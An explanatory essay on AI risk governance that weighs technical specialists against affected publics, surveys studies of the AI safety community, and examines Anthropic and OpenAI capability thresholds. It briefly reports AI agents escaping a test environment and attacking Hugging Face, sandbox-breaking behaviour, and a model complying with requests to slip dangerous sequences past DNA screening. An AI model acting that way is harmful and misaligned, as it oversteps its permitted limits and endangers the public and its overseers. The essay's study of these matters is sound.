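# Technical Expertise and Public Voice in AI Risk Governance

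## The argument about expertise and the reply to it

AI risk governance is the set of tests, rules and institutions that companies and governments use to decide how much danger from artificial intelligence they will accept. Since about 2023, much of it has relied on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as a set of hard virology questions or a simulated computer network for the model to break into. Developers and regulators compare the results with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which they require extra safeguards. Engineers and researchers in or close to the AI companies design most of these tests and interpret most of the results.

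Critics object that this gives a few specialists a privileged say over what counts as dangerous. They argue that affected publics (the workers, users and communities who bear the consequences of AI systems but don't make the decisions about them) end up without standing. Standing is a recognised right to be heard in a decision, to have one's evidence count, or to contest the result. Defenders reply that some of the dangers are catastrophic, such as mass casualties or a loss of human control over AI, and that judging them takes knowledge most people lack.

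### One release, five steps

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. Five steps led to the decision to release the model this way.

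1. Choosing which harms to test for. Anthropic works from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework (a company's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards). In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release, version 5.1, the tests under this policy cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against what its developers intended. Cyberattack, user wellbeing and bias get tests as well.
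2. Measuring. In one exercise, specialist teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results: 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, told Anthropic that they could not have finished in time without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Three outside bodies also tested the model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the non-profit METR, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).
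3. Setting the limit. A model has reached Anthropic's CB-1 level when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 when it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity holds back novel ones. For automated research the line is, roughly, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic wrote these limits itself, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists changes to its thresholds for both novel weapons and automated research.
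4. Deciding. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 and of the research threshold, rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, and released it.
5. Hearing objections. Four days earlier METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

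The research threshold stayed in dispute after the release. Mowshowitz cited an estimate that AI had sped up progress 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argued that nobody who held that estimate could rule out a doubling. He reported that Anthropic updated its share-offering filing one day after the release to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether the objections influenced the update.

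Any decision about AI risk raises the same questions: who chose the harms, who measured them, who set the limit, who made the decision, and who could object. In this release, the answer to the first four is mostly Anthropic, with outside help on measurement.

### The critics' argument

Few critics lay their case out step by step, but its premises are roughly these.

1. The risks that count in AI governance are the ones that evaluations measure.
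2. Only a small group of people can build those evaluations and read the results.
3. That group therefore sets the agenda: which harms get tests, limits and money.
4. People who bear other harms lose standing, because what they know does not register as evidence about risk.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made an early version of this case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They observed that AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems even as they claimed to invest heavily in safety research, and that the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the newest models. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical approach. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with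 Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises this approach as studying the risks of an AI system as part of the wider social arrangements around it.

Lazar still wanted engineers involved. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting he co-organised at Stanford in November 2023, which brought together safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he concluded that setting goals such as "safety" takes both deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

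Anthropic comes close to granting that evaluations define risk. In a research post that Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* in November 2026, the company said that calling a model safer means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built." Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this is a mistake, because benchmark scores describe a component while safety belongs to the whole system of people, organisations and machines around it. One of their examples is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used past healthcare costs to estimate how ill each patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been worried about bias. Some critics go further and accuse AI companies of "safety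 revisionism", meaning that they loosen terms older safety engineering had fixed.

The premise is too strong if it means that companies measure only catastrophe, since Anthropic also tests for bias and wellbeing. But the thresholds concern weapons, cyberattack and automated research, and the tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released eight days after Anthropic's release, are nearly the same. The choice of categories matters because it can change whether a model is judged safe. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares a Californian bill aimed at mass casualties and huge financial losses with a White House blueprint aimed at discrimination and other unintended harms, and notes that a model could satisfy either one and fail the other.

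People outside the developers can also build and read the tests, though much of the testing stays inside, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger write that social scientists, philosophers, designers and civil society groups helped to build the forms of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and algorithmic auditing that AI researchers now use. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that the expertise for reducing harm often lies outside the companies that develop the models. Mowshowitz, working from published documents, used a confidence interval to dispute Anthropic's verdict on its research threshold. Outsiders may be limited more by access than by skill. METR's *Independent Assessment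 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

The critics infer from the scarcity of technical skills that the people who have them control the agenda, and this is probably the weakest step in their argument. Vallor and Luger were writing about the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which focused on future "frontier" models and left out existing systems that officials considered low risk. They asked for whom the risk was low, and which technical expert can judge what makes a harm significant to you. These are good questions, but the government set the summit's scope, and ministers could have chosen a different subject even if specialists supplied the vocabulary and the worry.

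*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) illustrates the loss of standing with a case about face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition system to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photos. It reported false matches, 40% of them people of colour, and concluded that the police should not use such a tool. Amazon answered that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for a high-risk task. Amazon's idea of protection came from its dealings with customers, while the ACLU's came from what the public is owed. Dobbe and colleagues want formal channels for dissent during the design, training and deployment of a system. They also note that a handful of American cities banned municipal face recognition, so people without standing in Amazon's process did gain some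 through city politics.

### The specialists' reply

Defenders of specialist judgment can fully accept the Rekognition and healthcare stories. In both, the system was already in use, and someone could show whom it failed. Nobody can give that kind of evidence about a pandemic that an attacker has not yet engineered with a model's help, so the evidence has to come from people who can build a proxy for the event and interpret the result.

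The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from the biosecurity group SecureBio describes a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent will help get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening software that DNA suppliers use. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would never have encountered the problem and no complaint could have revealed it. The problem still mattered because attackers can sometimes get around filters and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

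Some of the evidence is also secret for reasons other than avoiding embarrassment. A full account of what a model still gets wrong about weapons would help people who want to misuse it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The commercial reason is weaker than the second, and an outsider cannot tell which one explains a given deletion.

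Some harms may also be irreversible. Kroll and colleagues cite the aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood", because the industry learned from its crashes. A society can learn that way when each accident is bounded. It may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic, or with an AI system that its operators can no longer shut down, so waiting for affected people to speak up means waiting too long. Risks of this size also affect everyone. Wang, a critic of this view, acknowledges that the question "safety for whom?" may look irrelevant to people who think humanity's fate is at stake.

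In reply, the critics can point to Kroll and colleagues, who examined disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They found that people had known of the hazards beforehand, but organisations had failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. Better measurement would not have helped much. Still, the people who knew about *Challenger*'s faulty seals worked at NASA and its contractors, so the case supports protecting dissenting insiders more directly than it supports giving the public a say.

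### Aims, means and kinds of expertise

The specialists' reply needs a division of labour between citizens and experts, which the political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) has worked out in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and later essays. He argues that citizens should choose the basic aims of their society, and experts and officials should choose the means. Citizens remain in charge as long as the rest of the system faithfully pursues those aims. Because citizens who do not understand the means need some way to tell whether the experts are being faithful, Christiano relies on parties, interest groups and rival experts to keep watch.

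Applied to the November release, this division gives specialists less authority than they might hope for. They do the measuring, but choosing the harms and setting the limit look much more like aims, and a company did both. A defender could say that nobody disputes the aim of preventing mass-casualty attacks, and that Anthropic filled a gap legislatures had left. That is fair for the broad aim, but it does not settle acceptable risk, the amount of risk a society will bear for a given benefit. Anthropic admitted that the filters on Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests, because it wanted a wide safety margin. With version 5.2 it recorded about 40% fewer blocks in biology, and it maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. False alarms burden the biologists whose requests are blocked, while everyone shares the risk from misses. Test results cannot determine how to weigh one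 against the other. Deciding the burden of proof, or who must show what before a model counts as safe, requires a similar value judgment.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that science can pose but not settle. One such question is whether a very small dose of radiation, 150 millirem, raises the mutation rate in mice by the 0.5% that theory predicts. A direct experiment at the usual 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice. Another is whether a reactor's chance of catastrophic failure is one in ten million per year. To confirm that figure, engineers would have to run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Both are questions of fact that can't be answered in practice. Weinberg thought that scientists facing such a question owe the public an honest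 statement of where the science stops, and that the public has a claim to take part beyond that point.

Whether a model could "functionally replace" a rare weapons expert seems to be a question of this kind. Nobody is going to run the direct experiment. Anthropic had expert teams, graders and a feasibility score, but it still had to use judgment to reach its CB-2 verdict. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but complained that he could not tell what higher number would have reversed it. This is a problem for the specialists' reply, which is most persuasive about rare, enormous, untested events, the same events Weinberg thought scientists could say least about.

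In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans also ask who should take part in a technical decision once we admit that credentials are not everything. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to talk seriously with the people who do it. Some people gain contributory expertise by living or working with a hazard, without earning a certificate. Collins and Evans also separate the political side of a decision, where everyone with a stake has a right to a say, from the technical side, where a person's say depends on what they know, whether or not they have a degree.

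This applies to both sides. People who bear the harm have a claim over aims and limits, but that does not by itself make them good at designing a virology test, and critics sometimes assume it does. Machine-learning engineers have contributory expertise in models and quite possibly none in pathogens, policing or hospital work. Vallor and Luger's best example is the car industry, where the engineers were experts in too little of the subject. They designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died at far higher rates. Mowshowitz, who disputes a system card as an outsider, is a decent example of interactional expertise.

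### What evidence would count

The strongest evidence for the critics would be cases in which affected people reported a harm early and developers carried on because their tests had no way to include the report. The healthcare model is not quite such a case, since it took academic researchers to expose the flaw. It supports involving a wider range of experts, but is weaker support for giving patients a voice. If wider participation left the list of harms and the limits on them unchanged, that would count against the critics. The different camps may also conflict less than their rhetoric suggests, since the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* reports significant overlap in what they want from AI.

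Findings like SecureBio's support the specialists, particularly when they are dated, precede the release and lead to a fix. But one such finding is weak evidence that the system is reliable, and contradictory results from specialists testing the same model would weaken the case. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that a second outside group, Sequitur Research, found large gains in the new model's biological abilities where SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Someone therefore had to choose which result to act on, which makes it harder to claim that the evidence determined the decision. The disagreement does not justify giving the decision to laypeople, however, since they have no third measurement to offer.

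Limits that shift whenever a model approaches them would do even more damage. The cleanest check would be for a company to publish, before testing, which results would stop or change a release. Outsiders would then need to see enough of the evidence to judge whether the company kept its promise. METR had what it called unprecedented access to Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks, and judged that the company's public risk report understated how much its research was speeding up. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make it harder for anyone else to check METR's work.

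## Who counts as an expert in AI safety

The critics assume that the people who build and interpret AI safety tests are a small group with similar views. Researchers have checked this by describing how the community recruits and funds itself, counting its publications, mapping who works with whom, and surveying a large panel of people who qualify as experts.

Who counts as an expert in AI safety depends a good deal on what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a field's boundary affects which researchers the public regards as experts and who gets into political discussions. They propose that AI safety should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but find that in practice the community often treats work on bias, privacy or misinformation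 as marginal.

### A community with its own institutions

In 2023 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton described AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas came from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally) and the study of threats to humanity's survival. According to CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they analysed four areas: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

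Ahmed and colleagues illustrate how these fit together with an imaginary undergraduate. She joins a student group that reads books such as *Superintelligence*, finds web forums on the future of AI, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the forums. She eventually realises that the community behind her career choices also influences how companies, universities and governments think about AI. She never has to persuade anyone who doubts the community's starting assumptions.

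Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives examples of that insularity. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities rarely submit to the main machine learning conferences. One of their reasons was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The AI Alignment Forum, an important discussion site, admits people who have earned existing members' trust, and its moderators do not consider a job in the field sufficient.

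The same people also move between the organisations that are supposed to check one another. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk report, grew out of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. METR still contradicted Anthropic in that review, so these ties haven't made it a reliable ally of the companies. Shared background may instead affect which risks they debate, because METR and Anthropic were arguing about one that both already thought important.

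Much of the money also comes from a few sources. Ahmed and colleagues were writing just after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund had put large sums into the community in 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has since become probably the best-known funder. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, puts the 2025 grants of the organisation's capacity-building team at over $150 million. That team had 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. A small circle of donors with similar views also pays for much of the training that new safety researchers receive.

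None of this proves that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and left AI ethics out, so they had nothing to compare it with. Academics also have favourite funders and friends on review panels, and they often marry each other.

One group of researchers has questioned the evidence for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compared studies of it with ape language research from fifty years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the scheming papers, and that these authors already believe very powerful AI may arrive soon. The critics wanted stricter experiments because they took the risk seriously.

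### What the field publishes

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Mírian Silva of Black in AI Safety & Ethics and Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute tested whether safety research covers harm to Black people. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics.

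A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes, which were safety, ethics, reliability, and general machine learning. A second pass over the 8,374 papers that looked like safety or ethics removed those in which the concern was a side note and coded the rest for methods, evidence, and any mention of harm to people. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook ethics.

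| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| study deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| carry out an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none of them name Black communities. Other researchers have found that some of the safety field's own tools, including filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, but they framed and published those findings as ethics research. The table also supports the critics' claim about standing, because safety papers almost never use the interviews, complaints and records of what went wrong that people who live with an AI system could contribute.

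The contrast between 11% and 78% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the definitions produce part of it. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, and safety as research on keeping highly capable systems from misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They normally classified a paper about social bias in a language model as ethics. Their coding rules also did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing a mass-casualty attack could be coded as mentioning no harm.

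They chose the narrow definition because it matches the frontier safety frameworks, most of which have no threshold for discrimination. They acknowledge that race research is classed as ethics partly because of this definition. To get around this, they checked how often safety papers mention race, which words the abstracts use for racial harm, and where the papers appear. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. This finding is more robust than the general comparison. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, the two classes would mostly merge, and about 55% of the combined papers would mention harm to people.

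Other limits affect the details. The model did not read full texts, so it missed anything that appeared only in the body of a paper. When a second model's label differed, one of the two authors decided the label and kept the original in 96 of 131 cases. The labels for race and social harm were fairly reliable, but the labels for whether a paper was mainly concerned with safety or ethics were less reliable.

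Two-thirds of ethics papers rely on automated metrics, and about a tenth use data from participants. Only 94 of the 4,226 papers have participatory or community-centred design as their main topic. A government that replaced its safety advisers with ethics researchers would get advisers who think much more about harm to the public, but most of them would not have consulted the public in their research either.

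Some of the counts contradict the critics. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) make up 72% of the safety papers. Control, deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. So catastrophic risk has not taken over academic AI research, though these counts don't measure its influence on policy.

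The 1.3% figure does not show that few people work on these subjects, because Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops, industry reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where new evaluations would often appear. Companies and outside evaluators publish many of their tests in their own reports. If most of the work behind capability thresholds is in such reports, regulators and companies are relying on work that the wider research community has not reviewed. That would make the group of experts on catastrophic risk narrower than the field of AI safety as a whole.

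### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration instead of content. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed based on the keywords in their papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers.

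Their main result is that 83.1% of co-author links join people in the same category. They also counted the steps from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher through shared co-authors. Five steps connect 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random, so the separation is real but moderate.

Roytburg and Miller interpret the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one side, but 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. Both can be true only if mixed authors hardly collaborate, which seems unlikely, so the calculation probably leaves them out or assigns them to a side. An author also needs only one paper with a keyword from each list to count as mixed. The network suggests that researchers who stick to one subject mostly write with others who do the same, while a large share of regular authors have at least touched on both.

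The connection between the safety and ethics communities depends on a few very prolific authors, as is usual in co-author networks. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and the figure is still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller conclude from the first figure that the connection is fragile, but it is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

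The two studies also disagree about who belongs to the field. Silva and Oduro compared labels for 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. They agreed with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels, because Roytburg and Miller had included general work on robustness and reliability. Under this broad definition, AI safety experts are a large and varied group that includes people who make image classifiers more dependable, while the narrow definition covers only people who work on the subjects in company frameworks. Critics who say that a few safety experts dominate AI governance should state that they are using the narrow definition, because their claim depends on it.

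Co-authorship has an obvious limit as a measure of openness, since people can read and argue with work by researchers they never write with.

### A panel of 272 experts

Another way to find out who counts as an expert is to look at whom researchers invite for expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 people took part and 214 completed all three rounds.

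To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. Relevant jobs included posts at AI research labs, safety organisations, government AI agencies, think tanks and universities. Some participants joined by invitation or on a colleague's recommendation, and others volunteered. Participants lived in 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America, and 68% were men.

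These rules admit a much wider group than the engineers at a few companies. They still exclude people with the experience-based knowledge that Collins and Evans described, unless those people also have the right job or publications. A warehouse worker who had spent ten years under an algorithmic scheduling system would not have qualified through that experience alone.

The panel rated 24 kinds of risk. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest expected severity over five years, at 3.49 out of 5. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The gaps are too small to rank these five risks. When all participants could name three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

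The panel's judgments are probably the best evidence against the idea that experts see only exotic dangers. The panel thought that inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even after companies and governments had taken practical precautions. If company thresholds ignore such harms, that is because someone chose which expert concerns to turn into rules, not because too few experts worry about them.

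The probabilities deserve caution. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled general forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Participants also rated severity only in areas they knew, so some severity ratings come from as few as 34 people.

The researchers also had to choose a definition of catastrophe. They settled on more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage to society on a comparable scale. They had first set the financial limit at $10 billion, but a pilot with six experts showed that this was too low, because some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year and would have counted as catastrophes. Earlier work on global catastrophes supports the higher figure.

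The panel judged the most vulnerable groups to be AI users and affected stakeholders, a category that includes the general public and employees subject to AI decisions. Participants assigned responsibility for fixing the problems mainly to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies, and little of it to either vulnerable group. One argued that blaming people who lack the power to reduce a risk would only add to the harm. That is reasonable, but the survey did not ask about these groups' standing, which is a separate question from their responsibility.

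### What a closed field noticed early

Defenders can accept most of this and reply that the safety community became insular because nobody else would listen. Much of the thinking about alignment began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago. According to Transformer, most academics regarded such work as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to that of people being recruited to a religion. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert et al., 2021) still described AI safety as a nascent field without a conference of its own.

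A community in that position had to build its own forums and find its own donors. If it had waited for established departments to approve of the subject, far fewer people would now know how to test whether a model will deceive or help with weapons. Being closed also has practical advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

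The Delphi results give the defence some support, since a broad panel put dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks. The panel was not fully independent, because staff of safety organisations were eligible and anyone could apply. But it included people from other specialisms, and the worry clearly extends beyond the original network.

This history shows that the safety community deserved an earlier hearing, but it is weaker support for letting that community decide alone. Early alignment researchers had a warning that people with better credentials would not consider, and critics say roughly the same of affected publics today. Being early about one danger also doesn't make a group good at judging others, and a closed group worried about the wrong thing would feel just as certain.

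Insularity has probably harmed technical research as well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's internal workings) "misguided", and attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Interpretability in general is the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's count, with about a third of all safety papers. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and so keep reinventing existing methods.

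## How companies set capability thresholds

The Delphi panel thought that inequality and unemployment could cause a catastrophe by 2030, yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a capability threshold for either. Companies decide what gets a threshold in their frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. The companies wrote them voluntarily, but the European Union and California now refer to such frameworks in their rules for advanced AI, so a company's own wording can carry legal weight.

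### From a risk area to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because OpenAI later applied it to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest level for cyberattack. OpenAI begins by choosing risk areas. It tracks a capability closely only if the harm that could follow meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to the harm.
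- Measurable: testers can build evaluations that closely track the potential for harm.
- Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could have caused it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the damage at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

Three areas pass, namely biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research.

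These criteria account for much of the exclusion that critics tend to blame on engineers' attitudes. Affected people can mostly testify to harms that have already happened to them, which are hard to call net new. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants one at a time also does its damage gradually. The wording leaves room to argue that AI makes discrimination possible on a new scale, but the discrimination would still have to cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI works on bias through other policies, and it says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

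OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe and do, as a tracked risk. Its Critical threshold described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief it had given them. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

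The next step is to word the thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it opens an unprecedented kind of route. For cyberattack, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

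OpenAI then tests the model in two rounds. The first uses automated evaluations, and OpenAI chooses in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside assessments. The testers try to find the most an attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. The preset scores are only advisory, and OpenAI bases its final decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This makes it hard for an outsider to show that the company ignored its own test.

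A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage inside the company, through a malicious employee or its own misbehaviour. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, praised the clearer structure but complained that the safeguard sections did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

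### Who decides and who can change the rules

At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. Employees can request a summary of the results and raise concerns about violations, but users and the wider public have no equivalent right.

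Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only company to describe a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. It scored 75% on that criterion, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 0%. An outsider cannot tell from most of the frameworks who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

The three companies are more alike in how they change their rules. Each writes its own framework and can revise it without outside approval. OpenAI replaced its first version in 2025, Google DeepMind has revised its framework more than once since 2024, and Anthropic has changed some of its thresholds. Some revision is healthy, because a threshold written before anyone had seen the capability is likely to be a poor fit. But Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. Without a published change log, such as the one OpenAI included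 in 2025, it is hard for outsiders to tell good revisions from bad ones.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other company. Even with these conditions, the clause ties the amount of acceptable risk partly to what the least careful competitor does. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk this way, so their standards could fall together.

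### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold.

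OpenAI ran or commissioned the tests and judged the results itself. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser when the browser opened a single file, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

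This evidence is impressive, but it does not quite match the wording of the threshold. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and a flaw-finding demonstration does not cover every severity. OpenAI may have had further results, or may have decided that the gap was too small to matter. Either way, it interpreted a vague rule cautiously and accepted a delay as a result. That reflects well on the company's judgment, but it also shows that applying the rule requires a lot of judgment.

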